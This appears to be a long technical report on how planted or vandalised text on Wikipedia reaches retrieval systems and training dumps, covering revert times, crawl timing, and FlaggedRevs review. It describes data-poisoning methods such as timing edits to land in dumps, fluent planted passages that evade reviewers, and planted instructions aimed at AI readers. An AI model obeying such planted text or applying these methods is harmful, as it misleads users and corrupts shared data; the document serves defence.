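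Good prose is also easier to produce than it was when these models were trained. Bayer and Bri report on a study presented in May 2026, in which participants judged AI edits to be more neutral and fluent than human ones. Wikipedia's standards call for neutral, fluent writing, so honest contributors benefit from this help too, and a classifier can't treat good style as suspicious. The multilingual model's training data ends in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it contains few examples of planted text written with AI tools. Retraining on newer edits would help only with the planted text that people had recognised and reverted.

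The election study suggests that problematic edits with lower revert risk can stay up for long periods. Formisano and colleagues labelled more than 1,700 edits by hand and found that Wikipedia's editors responded quickly to those with high revert risk. Overt misinformation was rare, at about 1% of the labelled edits, and more often involved biased language than factual errors. That is only roughly 17 cases, and politicians' pages get far more attention during an election than articles on minor local subjects do.

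The code and training data for the Wikidata model are public. Its makers published them so that others could inspect and improve the system, but they acknowledge that this could also help people design edits that the model won't flag. A retrieval system that relies on a low score from the model has no independent check on a claim planted this way.

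## How long does planted text stay up, and when does a crawl or snapshot catch it?

Editors and bots remove most vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but a small share stays up for months or years. That share can account for most of the time that bad text spends on the site, so the average time to removal is a poor guide to how much of it a retrieval system will pick up. The amount also depends on whether the system fetches pages live, uses a crawler's stored copies or loads a published dump. Waiting a day before using a new revision would keep out most planted edits, but not those that go unnoticed for longer.

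### From seconds to years

The exposure window is the time from when planted text is saved until it is removed. In the bridge article, it was 26 minutes, from Visitor88's edit at 14:05 to Devi's revert at 14:31.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia* describes four speeds of removal. Filters block some edits before publication, and bots revert others within seconds. Volunteers who watch the list of recent changes or particular pages usually act within minutes. Text that gets past them stays up until somebody comes across it, which tends to take days and occasionally years.

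Wikipedia editors have long repaired obvious damage quickly. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, cite a 2004 study which found that editors took a median of 2.8 minutes to restore pages that vandals had emptied. A false sentence can stay up much longer, since it looks like the rest of the article. The paper also describes the article on the journalist John Seigenthaler, which for months falsely linked him to the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

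A small study in The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper, found both patterns in one sample. Its author opened 100 random articles and timed the most recent clear case of vandalism in each. There were 25 cases:

| Time until correction | Cases |
|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | 15 |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 1 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 4 |
| 1 day to 2 weeks | 2 |
| About 15 weeks | 1 |
| Still there when the author looked | 2 |

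The study's median correction time of four minutes leaves out the two uncorrected cases. Including them raises it to five minutes. The mean for the 23 corrected cases is about 5.2 days, but it falls to 14 hours without the longest case. The author concluded that the mean is useless here because one more long-lived case can change it completely.

Readers of the study pointed out two problems with its sample, which included only the latest case of vandalism from each article. Using one case per article gives too little weight to pages that vandals attack constantly, where editors are probably quicker, so typical removal looks too slow. Using the latest case can also miss an older, subtler one on the same page, which makes long-lived vandalism look too rare.

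In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) analysed far more data, covering all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reverts by the phrases editors use to describe them and measured how long after the previous edit each revert came. About half came within five minutes, 68% within an hour and 90% within a day.

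These figures cover reverted edits of every kind, including good ones. They also understate exposure when the bad text came from an earlier edit, because the method starts counting at the latest one. The paper's average of 2.5 hours is probably too low. If a tenth of the edits lasted more than a day, they alone would add at least 2.4 hours to the average.

More recent data on newcomers includes a larger share of slow reverts. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) started from 16,381 newcomer edits that Wikipedia had tagged as reverted and found the reverting revision for 98.6% of them. 12,666 of those reverts came within 48 hours, so about 22% of the matched edits stayed up longer. Many of these longer-lasting edits may have been ordinary contributions that somebody later disagreed with. In 1,375 of the faster cases, newcomers undid their own edits, often after a small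 mistake or a test, so those cases don't measure how quickly other people noticed a problem.

Some measurements exclude, by definition, the vandalism that stays up longest. A plan on Wikimedia Phabricator for measuring the median time to revert vandalism counts only reverts within 12 hours. Applying that rule to the 25 cases from 2009 would drop the five longest and give a median of two minutes.

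Even if only a small share of reverted edits stay up for long, that is still a lot of edits. According to *HelloFresh* (2024), people made about 7 million edits to Wikipedia in January 2024, and editors reverted about 300,000 of them. If a tenth of the reverted edits stayed up for more than a day, as in the earlier English data, that would be about 30,000 edits. Most were probably harmless, but a retrieval system can't identify the harmful ones by how long they lasted.

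### When the bot was offline

ClueBot NG, the bot that reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treats these outages as a natural experiment. While the bot was down, the overall time to revert almost doubled. At first, people reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually got to them.

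The result suggests that the bot affects how soon bad text disappears more than whether it disappears at all. That is less reassuring for a system that reads a page an hour after an edit than for an encyclopaedia. A waiting time that works well while the bot is running would let more bad text through when the bot is down.

How long planted text stays up probably also differs between language editions. Wikimedia Phabricator lists nine Wikipedia editions whose communities built their own anti-vandalism bots, including the Spanish, French, Persian and Romanian ones. Vandalism is likely to stay up longer on an edition with no bot and few patrollers, so a developer should measure the time to revert separately for each edition before choosing a waiting time.

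### Counting readers instead of minutes

The harm done by bad text depends on how many people read it as well as how long it lasts. Priedhorsky and colleagues at the University of Minnesota weighted both surviving words and damage by page views. They estimated the views of each revision from a sample of Wikipedia's server logs and older traffic figures. The chance that a typical page view showed damaged text was small, but it grew over the study period, which ended in October 2006.

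Planted text can do far more damage on a neglected page than on a busy one if it stays up much longer. If a page gets 1,000 views a day and somebody removes the text after four minutes, about three people will have seen it. If the text lasts 15 weeks on a page with 10 views a day, about 1,050 people will have seen it.

Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed an article and how often they edited it, so designers of a retrieval system can't assume that editors often check a widely read page for mistakes.

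### Live fetch, crawl and dump

AI systems can read a wiki in three ways. They can fetch a page live and get its current revision. They can read a copy stored by a crawler, which stays the same until the crawler's next visit. Or they can read a dump, a file of the whole wiki that the site publishes for download. Wikimedia published dumps of English Wikipedia twice a month when Carlini and colleagues studied them.

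Take a crawler that visits the bridge article once a week, at a time unrelated to anyone's edits. If planted text stays up for less than a week, then:

chance of copying it = exposure window / time between visits

For the ferry advertisement, that is 26 minutes out of 10,080, or about 0.26%. But if the crawler does copy the advertisement, it stays in the stored page for a week after Devi removes it from the wiki. Averaged over many such cases, the stored copy contains the advertisement for 26 minutes, the same as the live page.

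| How the system reads the wiki | Chance of picking up the 26-minute advertisement | How long it then remains |
|---|---|---|
| Live fetch | Depends on whether anyone asks in those 26 minutes | Until Devi's revert |
| Weekly crawl | About 0.26% | Until the next crawl |
| Twice-monthly dump | About 0.1% | As long as anyone uses that dump |

Dumps are the least likely to catch a brief edit, but the consequences are worst if they do. Many people download the same file, and a later revert on the wiki doesn't change their copies. If a developer trains a model on the file, replacing the file afterwards won't remove what the model learned from it.

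Chatbots with web search can combine these methods. A search engine may find the page using its stored copy and supply an excerpt from that copy. The chatbot may or may not then open the live page. An answer that looks current can therefore contain a sentence that editors deleted days ago.

Crawls for training data discard most of what they copy. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on an ordinary web page would reach a training dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Software for extracting text kept 71.9% of planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages containing those comments passed the filters for language and quality:

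0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

The filters did not stop pages with planted comments much more often than pages with their original comments, 7.2% of which passed. Graf and colleagues inserted the planted comments into pages that a crawler had already copied, so moderators had no chance to delete them first. On a site with quick moderators, fewer planted comments would get through. But planted text would be more likely to end up in a search index that keeps most of the pages it crawls than in a heavily filtered training dataset.

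### Vandalism that reached search panels and assistants

Search engines and voice assistants have repeated vandalism from Wikimedia's sites, as iPhones did with the "Despacito" edit. In May 2018, Google's information panel for the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" among its ideologies, and Google said vandalism on Wikipedia was the cause.

Both errors were absurd enough for users to notice and share. A wrong opening date or an invented ferry company would attract much less attention. Cases involving chatbots are also harder to confirm, because the wording changes from one answer to the next and each answer may draw on several pages. The few confirmed cases are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens.

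### Could someone time an edit to reach a dump?

The calculation for crawls and dumps applies only if nobody times an edit to the copying. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia's dump process copied pages in a predictable order, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach a given article. An edit timed this way could remain in the dump permanently, even if it lasted only minutes on the live site.

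The team made no edits to Wikipedia. They combined past dump records with the revert times described above to estimate what share of well-timed edits would end up in a dump. For that to happen, someone has to save the edit before the dump process copies the page, and nobody can revert it before then:

share in the dump = average over articles of [P(saved in time) × P(not reverted before copying)]

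An earlier edit is more likely to be in time for the dump but gives editors longer to revert it. At the best compromise, a single attempt would succeed in an estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles if nothing else stopped it. This doesn't mean that 6.5% of any real dump contains planted text.

The figure looks low next to the finding that 32% of reverted edits last more than an hour, mainly because Carlini and colleagues made cautious assumptions. They knew only roughly when the process had copied each page, so they required the edit to come before the earliest possible copying time and survive until the latest. They also allowed only one attempt per page.

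Other assumptions make the estimate too high. It leaves out limits on how fast an account can edit and the blocks that would follow a burst of bad edits, so nobody could realistically alter 6.5% of the encyclopaedia. The team also chose the best compromise after seeing the data. The revert times come from ordinary reverted edits, but crude vandalism would probably be removed faster and a fluent false sentence more slowly.

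The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. Estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of the 35, 22 were higher than the English estimate, mostly because copying a smaller wiki takes less time and follows a more regular schedule. The methods for recognising reverts were rougher in these languages, so the individual figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

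Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences, one of which is to copy pages in random order over a longer period so that outsiders can't predict when a given page will be copied. They estimate that spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of articles, provided nobody keeps restoring the planted text from other accounts.

The other defence is to copy the pages, hold the dump back for a while, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Corrections from other editors are left out because an attacker could use the delay to remove good text. In the English data, extending the time for review from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the dump.

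Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. The paper reports that six image datasets adopted its recommended fixes for a different attack, but it doesn't report any change to Wikipedia's dumps. It's unclear whether Wikimedia has since randomised the order or added a delay, so developers shouldn't rely on either.

Developers can apply much of the second defence themselves. Wikipedia tags edits that are later reverted, so a developer can wait a few days after a dump's date, check whether each page's latest revision in the dump now has that tag, and if so replace it with the last good revision. Wikimedia also publishes complete edit histories, which include the text of earlier revisions.

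### What waiting removes

A retrieval system that reads pages live can also wait until a new revision has gone a set time without a revert, and use the previous accepted revision in the meantime. This delays correct updates, but it keeps out planted edits that are reverted within that time, however well timed they are.

Here is an invented set of 1,000 planted edits, with removal times loosely based on the English data:

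| Number of edits | Time until removal |
|---|---|
| 700 | 5 minutes |
| 200 | 6 hours |
| 50 | 3 days |
| 40 | 60 days |
| 10 | Still there after a year |

If the system waits one day, it never uses the first 900 edits. It uses each of the other 100 from one day after the edit until removal, so text that lasts three days on the wiki is in use for two. The table below adds up that time for all the edits, counting one year from the saving of each:

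| Waiting time | Planted edits the system ever uses | Total time in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 6,252 days |
| 1 hour | 300 | 6,238 days |
| 1 day | 100 | 6,100 days |
| 1 week | 50 | 5,700 days |

Waiting a week keeps out 95% of the planted edits but reduces the total time that planted text is in use by only 9%. The 700 edits removed most quickly account for less than two and a half days of that total, while the ten that nobody notices account for 3,650 days.

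Which column matters more depends on when people ask questions and which pages they ask about. If questions are spread evenly across all pages and times, the total time in use determines how many answers contain planted text, and waiting hardly helps. If most questions concern busy pages where editors remove bad text quickly, waiting prevents many more bad answers than the right-hand column shows. Waiting helps most during a news event, when thousands of people may ask about the same page within an hour.

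Waiting works only if the system also checks the page's later edits. Otherwise, the delay only changes when the system is exposed to planted text. Suppose it always reads pages as they stood exactly 24 hours earlier. At 14:15 on 3 November, it would retrieve the bridge article from 14:15 on 2 November, which contains the ferry advertisement. It would serve that revision even though Devi had reverted it almost a day before.

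A new article is harder to handle because it has no earlier revision to use during the wait. Ignoring the article until the wait is over avoids hoaxes that editors find quickly, but hoaxes like Zhemao's would still get through after a week or even a year. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) notes that little is known about hoaxes compared with vandalism, which researchers have studied extensively. Estimates of how long planted text lasts are therefore based mainly on the kinds that editors recognise most easily.

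Waiting also does not filter out text that editors see and have no reason to remove. *Small edits, large models* (2026) studied 125 edits by a group of volunteers who added information about animal welfare to Wikipedia, and found that the edits measurably changed how language models responded on those topics. The edits were factual and followed the site's policies, so they were not planted text in the sense used here, and a longer wait would only have delayed their effect.

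## What does it mean that a page version has been reviewed?

A system that waits before using a new revision depends on somebody noticing a bad edit in the meantime. Some editions of Wikipedia go further and hide newcomers' edits from readers until a trusted editor has looked at them. This keeps a lot of vandalism out of sight. But reviewers only have to look for obvious problems, and the software automatically approves trusted editors' own edits, so a reviewed version can still contain false claims. On English Wikipedia, this kind of review covers only about 0.06% of articles.

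### How Flagged Revisions works

Flagged Revisions, or FlaggedRevs, is an extension to MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation developed it with Wikimedia Deutschland, a German non-profit that supports Wikipedia, and German Wikipedia introduced it in 2008. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) describes how most editions have set it up.

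The software treats each contributor as trusted or untrusted. People without accounts are always untrusted, as are accounts that are new or have few edits. Each Wikipedia edition sets its own threshold, and the software promotes accounts that reach it. German Wikipedia requires at least 300 edits and 30 edit comments.

When a trusted editor changes an article, the software marks the new revision as reviewed and readers see it immediately. When an untrusted contributor changes it, the revision goes into a queue and readers keep seeing the last reviewed version. A reviewer can then approve the edit, revert it, or correct it and publish the result. Some trusted editors are not reviewers. Their own edits appear immediately, but they can't approve anyone else's.

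If the bridge article had been on German Wikipedia, Visitor88's ferry advertisement would have gone into the review queue at 14:05. A retrieval system that fetched the page at 14:06, as an ordinary reader would, would have received revision 102, which doesn't contain the advertisement. Devi's revert at 14:31 would have removed the text before the public saw it.

The queue can also delay edits by trusted people. Suppose Marta corrects the bridge's length at 14:10, while the advertisement is still pending. Her revision also contains the advertisement, so it has to wait even though she is trusted. *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a fork, in which readers see one version of the article while editors work on another.

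Logged-in users see pending edits, which also appear in the page's public history. Software that requests the newest revision, instead of the version shown to logged-out readers, will therefore get the unreviewed text.

### Editions that show the latest version anyway

German Wikipedia's editors voted to keep showing readers the reviewed version. Other editions use FlaggedRevs but show everyone the latest revision, with a notice if nobody has reviewed it yet. A list on Wikimedia Phabricator, from a project to add maps to articles, includes the Belarusian, Bengali, Esperanto, Persian and Hindi editions among these. Some smaller communities asked for this setting because they had too few people to review edits promptly. Tran and colleagues point out that the setting removes nearly all of the system's protection, since readers see vandalism as soon as someone saves it.

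A retrieval system doesn't have to use the revision that an edition shows its readers. Even where readers see the latest revision, the software records which revisions reviewers have approved, so a developer could use the last approved revision of each page.

### Pending changes on English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia uses the same software under the name pending changes, but administrators switch it on for individual pages. According to Wikipedia's information page on pending changes, it is meant for seldom-edited pages that attract vandalism, copyright violations or improper claims about living people. Administrators are not supposed to use it as a precaution.

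Bayer and Clayoquot, in *Explaining the disappointing history of Flagged Revisions*, put FlaggedRevs' coverage of English Wikipedia in 2025 at about 0.06% of articles, which would be roughly 4,000 out of 7 million. On German Wikipedia, it covers nearly all articles. Almost no English article therefore has a reviewed version for a retrieval system to fetch, and the lack of one is no reason to distrust the page.

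English Wikipedia tried pending changes in 2010, dropped it in 2011 and brought it back in December 2012. In 2016 its editors rejected proposals to extend it to all articles or to whole groups, such as biographies of living people. They also approved a plan that year called deferred changes, which would have let bots, edit filters and the ORES classifier send suspicious edits to reviewers. The plan would have combined revert-risk scores with human review, but nobody did the technical work, and it was dormant by November 2017.

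### When nobody has looked

A revision can become an accepted one without a reviewer reading it. English Wikipedia's rules allow for several routes:

| How the revision becomes accepted | Who has checked the change, besides its author |
|---|---|
| A reviewer accepts it | That reviewer |
| A confirmed account saves it when nothing else is pending | Possibly nobody |
| Somebody reverts all the pending edits | Nobody needs to, since the text is the same as in the last accepted version |
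| A reviewer accepts a later pending revision | Possibly nobody has looked at the earlier one separately |

The second route is very easy to qualify for, since an account on English Wikipedia needs only four days and ten edits, compared with 300 edits on German Wikipedia. If Visitor88 had waited three more days and made a few small corrections, the software would have accepted the ferry advertisement immediately, even with pending changes switched on.

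The last route can mislead software that reads old revisions. Suppose one newcomer adds an advertisement, and another removes it and adds a useful sentence. A reviewer who accepts the second newcomer's revision also implicitly accepts the first one's, which contains the advertisement, although that earlier revision isn't labeled with the reviewer's name.

Acceptance also tends to be permanent. Wikipedia's guideline on reviewing pending changes advises against withdrawing an automatic acceptance, even of vandalism, because doing so has no effect on old revisions. Editors revert the vandalism instead, and the bad revision keeps its label. A retrieval system should therefore use the latest accepted revision of a page rather than any accepted one. When administrators switch off pending changes for a page, all the labels disappear from its history.

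### What a reviewer has to check

English Wikipedia describes reviewing as a quick check. A reviewer sees the difference between the last accepted revision and the newest one, and can usually decide from that alone. Under the guideline, reviewers should generally refuse a revision if they find any of these problems:

- vandalism or obvious nonsense
- a violation of the policy on living people
- an obvious copyright violation
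- a legal threat, a personal attack or libel

Reviewers aren't required to check whether an edit is accurate. They don't have to be experts on the subject and take no responsibility for whether the edits they accept are correct. If an edit seems biased or poorly sourced, they may accept it, fix it or revert it, and other editors should not scold them for accepting it.

The guideline specifically covers changes made without a new source, which may be "sneaky vandalism". If someone changes a figure, the reviewer should check whether the article already cites a source for it, since that source may have been updated. The reviewer can also search for another source. If none is easy to find and there is no good reason to suspect vandalism, the edit is acceptable.

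Here is how reviewers would probably treat some additions to the bridge article under these rules:

| Addition by a new account | Likely result |
|---|---|
| An insult in capital letters | Reverted |
| "Travellers should book the Corran ferry." | Probably reverted, but partly at the reviewer's discretion |
| "The bridge closed to traffic in October 2026", citing a newspaper that never reported it | Probably accepted, unless the reviewer looks up the newspaper |

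German Wikipedia has a similar standard. Its *Page review statistics* (2024) describes the site's 22,025 reviewers as established users who can "spot-check" revisions. In February 2026, English Wikipedia had 8,201 reviewers, plus 822 administrators who could also review revisions.

Editors have never fully agreed on what the check is for. In the discussions that Tran and colleagues collected, one German editor asked whether "obvious" vandalism includes deliberately false information, and an English editor asked whether reviewers have to check that an offline book cited in an edit exists. Some German editors wanted the mark to certify that an article was entirely correct, while a Polish moderator complained that some reviewers were already demanding more than the rules required. The same mark can stand for a glance at the change or a careful reading of its sources, and a retrieval system can't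 distinguish between them.

### What happened in 17 editions

The 2022 study by Tran and colleagues is the main evidence of what reviewing achieves. It covers 17 Wikipedia editions that adopted FlaggedRevs, including the German, Polish, Russian, Arabic and Turkish ones. The team counted edits to articles in each of the 12 months before and after each edition switched the system on. They then used interrupted time series analysis to test whether the counts jumped at that point or their trend changed.

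Their main measure was the number of visible reverted edits, meaning edits that reached readers before somebody reverted them. To give large and small editions equal weight, they expressed every count in standard deviations, a measure of how much that edition's monthly figures varied. The immediate changes were:

| Contributors | Visible reverted edits | All reverted edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
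| Unregistered | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.63 |
| Registered, first edits | −1.76 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Registered, returning | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

Visible reverted edits fell sharply for the two groups whose work had to wait for review. They fell only slightly for returning editors, and that drop could be due to chance. This was expected because the software approved most of these editors' changes automatically.

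A drop of 1.78 standard deviations is nearly as large as this kind of measure allows. If a count stays at one level for 12 months and at a lower level for the next 12, the drop is about 2 standard deviations, whatever its size. A fall from a steady 100 edits a month to a steady 90 would give about 2, and so would a fall from 100 to zero. The result is therefore strong evidence that the system hid bad edits, but it doesn't show what share of them it hid.

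Some effect was likely, since the software hides untrusted edits by design. The study also misses false claims that nobody noticed, as do the tests of WikiTrust and the revert-risk models.

At least five of the 17 editions (Belarusian, Bengali, Esperanto, Persian and Interlingua) are also on Phabricator's list of those that show readers the latest revision. The study assumes that readers saw only approved versions. If any of the five already showed the latest revision in its first year with FlaggedRevs, its readers saw more bad edits than the study counted.

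Reviewers seem to find problems other people miss. When an edition switched on FlaggedRevs, the software also sent old edits by untrusted contributors for review, and reverts of unregistered people's edits rose steeply that month. Some of the reverted text had presumably been on the site for a long time without anyone objecting. The paper doesn't report how much of it was false or harmful, and some may have been merely clumsy.

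### Did reviewing put people off?

The system hid bad edits without making them a smaller part of what people submitted, since the share of edits that people reverted did not change significantly in any group. Supporters had hoped that delaying edits would make vandals give up and everyone else take more care, while critics had worried that contributors would lose interest, but neither happened on a large scale.

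Unregistered people made fewer edits, by 0.63 standard deviations. The paper says this decline fails its stricter test for chance results, but the reported p-value of 0.003 is below the test's stated cutoff of 0.00625, so the decline should probably be taken seriously. First-time registered editors, whose work also had to wait for review, contributed as much as before.

The team studied nearly two million contributors who made their first edits within 90 days of the change, and counted them as returning if they edited again within 60 days. Among registered newcomers whose first edits never reached readers, an estimated 67% returned before FlaggedRevs, and the rate was about 2% lower afterwards.

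Tran and colleagues conclude that fears about the system may have been overstated. But their method had an 80% chance of detecting an immediate change of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller but still moderate effects. Editions also differ enormously in how quickly they review edits, and an average over 17 of them may hide harm in the slowest.

### Why so few editions use it

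Only 25 of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions adopted FlaggedRevs, and the Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations in 2017. For their 2024 study, Tran and colleagues analysed 67 documents, mostly long discussions among editors, and interviewed seven people who knew the system well.

Many objections were about equality. After a year's trial, German Wikipedia's editors voted 905 to 362 to keep FlaggedRevs, but some opponents said it was turning Wikipedia into a class society. Editors on English Wikipedia raised the same concern, and some feared that reviewers would use their position to force through the content they preferred. Others thought newcomers would leave if they couldn't see their edits straight away. Hungarian Wikipedia tested this by switching the system off in 2017. Its administrators saw no effect on how many people stayed, and switched it back on.

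The foundation had little evidence on whether FlaggedRevs was harmful. A member of its moderation tools team told the researchers that colleagues believed it was, but that none could cite a figure.

Maintenance was another problem. The contractors who built the software had moved on, and one person was looking after it at the time of the interviews. Indonesian Wikipedia voted in 2017 to switch to something like the English system, but the foundation didn't approve the change until 2021, partly because its developers had misunderstood the request. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Creating tracking bug for ease of further future changes* quotes the extension's documentation, which describes the software as "clunky, complex and not recommended for production use".

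Reviewing also takes volunteers' time, and many editions have backlogs. Bayer and Clayoquot argue that the 2024 study gives this too little weight. The extra work for experienced editors was a major objection in English Wikipedia's discussions, but the study lists it among the technical challenges, as if it were solvable, and doesn't suggest how. They also note that six of the seven interviewees worked for the foundation, and that it is unclear how much the editors' discussions counted in the findings. They do credit the study with original work on relations between the foundation and the volunteers.

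The criticism seems fair. Better software could make each review quicker, but somebody still has to read the edits. Developers should therefore not expect reviewed versions in many more languages.

### Would reviewers notice well-written planted text?

The FlaggedRevs studies don't answer this, but a small test in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) addresses it more directly. Qian developed a method for producing planted text that reads smoothly, and compared it with two older methods whose output is clumsier. Three volunteers with experience editing Wikipedia read 50 passages from each method, laid out as Wikipedia paragraphs, and judged whether each would probably survive a first check by the volunteers who patrol new pages.

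| Source of the passages | Judged likely to survive |
|---|---|
| Qian's method | 78% |
| PoisonedRAG, an older method | 34% |
| Zhong and colleagues' older method | 12% |

The volunteers agreed with one another fairly well, but Qian treats this only as preliminary evidence of how plausible the passages look. The sample was small, and the volunteers may not be typical of the people who patrol Wikipedia. They also saw the passages without an account history or a surrounding article, and nobody tested what other editors would do later.

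All 150 passages were planted text, so the test doesn't show how often the volunteers would have rejected genuine writing. A separate evaluation in the paper included genuine documents. People flagged 14.7% of the documents from Qian's method as suspicious and 7.3% of the genuine ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

New-page patrollers judge a whole article, while reviewers of pending changes compare two revisions of an existing one and can see who made the change. Reviewers might therefore do better than the volunteers did. But their instructions don't require them to verify a fluent sentence, so there is little reason to expect them to catch most false ones.

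Planted instructions may be easier to spot, because a sentence telling an AI system to ignore its other sources would look out of place in an article about a bridge. A reviewer would also have good grounds to remove it. Neither Qian nor the FlaggedRevs studies tested this.

### What the mark is worth to a retrieval system

A reviewed mark is good evidence that a page is free of crude vandalism, but weak evidence that its claims are true. How much evidence the mark provides depends on how the revision received it.

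If a reviewer approved the edit, at least one experienced person chose to publish it after seeing what had changed. That is better evidence than an editor leaving text in place, which WikiTrust treats as approval. But the reviewer's approval applies only to the change. A reviewer who approves a new sentence about the bridge's length may not have read the paragraph on its history, which may contain a much older error.

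If the software approved the edit automatically, the mark means only that the author's account had reached the edition's threshold, honestly or not. A retrieval system that already uses account standing should therefore record manual and automatic approvals separately, and give extra credit only for manual approvals.

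## How out of date are reviewed and settled versions?

A page version that was correct when a reviewer approved it can be wrong an hour later. German Wikipedia has few articles with edits waiting for review, but nearly one in five Russian Wikipedia articles had them in 2022. Even a small backlog can produce many wrong answers, because people ask most about things that have just changed. Waiting for a reviewed or settled version is therefore much safer for settled subjects than for breaking news, where a long delay can do more harm than planted text.

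### Choosing which revision to read

Pinning means retrieving a chosen revision of a page instead of the latest one. The simplest method is to store a revision number. If a system always reads revision 102 of the bridge article, no later edit can affect its answers, and anyone can check which text an answer came from. That is useful for tests and audits, but the text gets older until a developer pins a newer revision.

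On editions with Flagged Revisions, the system can follow the latest reviewed version instead. Developers may have to write some of the code themselves. In October 2025, participants in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add FlaggedRevs API:Review support to Pywikibot* were still discussing what to call the functions for fetching a reviewed revision in Pywikibot, a toolkit for writing Wikipedia bots.

The method that works on any wiki is to use the newest version that has stood for a set time, here called the settled version. Software can find it like this:

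1. List the page's revisions, newest first.
2. Skip any revision that a later edit has reverted, however recent the revert.
3. Skip any revision younger than the waiting time, unless its text is identical to a version the system has already accepted.
4. Use the first revision that is left.

The time a revision has "stood" should run from when someone saved it, even if people have edited the page since. If a revision also had to remain the latest for a whole day, none would qualify on a page that people edit every ten minutes, and the pinned text would keep ageing until the editing stopped.

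The method also depends on recognising reverts. If Devi deletes the ferry advertisement by hand while rewriting the paragraph, her text matches no earlier revision, so the software may not detect the revert. If it doesn't, then with a one-day wait, revision 103 would qualify at 14:05 on 3 November. The system would use the advertisement for 26 minutes, until Devi's revision qualified.

Many articles include templates, which are blocks of text or code that several pages share, and pinning an article's own text doesn't pin its templates. Because of a fault reported on Wikimedia Phabricator, pages on Arabic Wikipedia kept showing an old version of a template after somebody had moved and edited it. A developer corrected the affected pages in July 2026. A retrieval system should therefore store the assembled page or pin the templates as well.

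### How long edits wait for review

On 29 June 2024, 7,579 of the 2,922,105 articles on German Wikipedia (0.26%) had edits waiting for review. The oldest waiting edit in each of those articles had been waiting for an average of 12 days and 17 hours. Edits by people who were not logged in waited a median of about 29 minutes and an average of nearly 27 hours. A tenth of these edits waited more than 15 hours, and a twentieth waited more than three and a half days.

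A wait of 29 minutes and a wait of 12 days can both be right, because the first describes all edits and the second describes only those still in the queue. Suppose a wiki gets 100 edits a day that need review, and reviewers deal with 99 of them after an hour and the other after 100 days. The median wait is an hour. But at any moment the queue contains about 100 of the slow edits and only four of the quick ones, so the edits in it have been waiting about 48 days on average.

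The gap is larger on Hungarian Wikipedia. In an undated reading on Wikimedia Phabricator, pages with pending edits had waited an average of 80 days and 12 hours, while the median wait for a logged-out user's edit was 3 hours and 35 minutes.

However, the figures for logged-out users are unreliable. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Flagged revs Special:ValidationStatistics update doesn't work* explains that the software keeps saving old values with new dates. In April 2017, the Hungarian page was labelled as up to date, but its median had not changed since December 2014. The fault doesn't affect the figures for the number of pages with waiting edits or the average age of those edits.

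These are the waits for logged-out users that the database held in April 2017:

| Wikipedia | Median wait | Average wait | Median unchanged since |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.0 hours | 7.9 hours | October 2016 |
| Hungarian | 3.6 hours | 26 hours | December 2014 |
| Albanian | 7.3 hours | 4.8 hours | November 2012 |
| Turkish | 7.1 hours | 4.5 days | April 2017 |
| Russian | 13.6 days | 19.9 days | December 2016 |
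| Ukrainian | 14.9 days | 122 days | April 2017 |

The Albanian average dates from December 2013, a year after the median beside it, so the two describe different edits. Only the Turkish and Ukrainian figures were up to date. Those two are enough to show how much editions differ, since half of the Ukrainian edits waited more than two weeks for review.

The fault lasted for years. Polish editors complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that their figures had hardly moved between 2015 and 2020. Wikimedia Phabricator's *flaggedrevs_statistics is holding millions of rows while FR needs only a handful* counts the different medians each wiki had recorded by late 2022. Turkish Wikipedia had 3,894, German had six, and Hungarian and Albanian had two each. The German median of 29 minutes may therefore be much older than June 2024. Developers later moved the job that updates the statistics to a new system.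 One reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that the new values looked reasonable next to the previous ones, but that comparison would not detect a number that had been stuck for years.

The page counts are better evidence, and they differ even more. In 2022, Russian Wikipedia had an average of 338,369 reviewed articles with newer edits waiting, up from 92,064 in 2011. That was 18.5% of all its articles. A system that used only reviewed versions would miss at least one edit to each of these articles. Some of those edits were surely vandalism or trivial corrections, so the share of articles with outdated facts was lower.

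Wikimedia doesn't make these trends easy to follow. A request on Wikimedia Phabricator to include them on Wikimedia's official statistics site, *Add flagged revision status statistics to Wikistats 2.0*, is still open with low priority. A developer who plans to rely on reviewed versions should measure the delays from the edit histories.

### Why a few stale pages can mean many stale answers

Wikipedia has had about 508 million page views a day over the past decade, according to the Pew Research Center, and about 6% of them, or roughly 30 million a day, were on German Wikipedia. If those views were spread evenly across articles, about 79,000 a day would go to the 0.26% of articles with edits waiting for review.

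But readers concentrate on certain articles. The 17 February traffic report in The Signpost (2026) was headlined "Deaths, killings, films, and the Olympics". A death, an election result or a flood sends people to an article just when its old text has become wrong.

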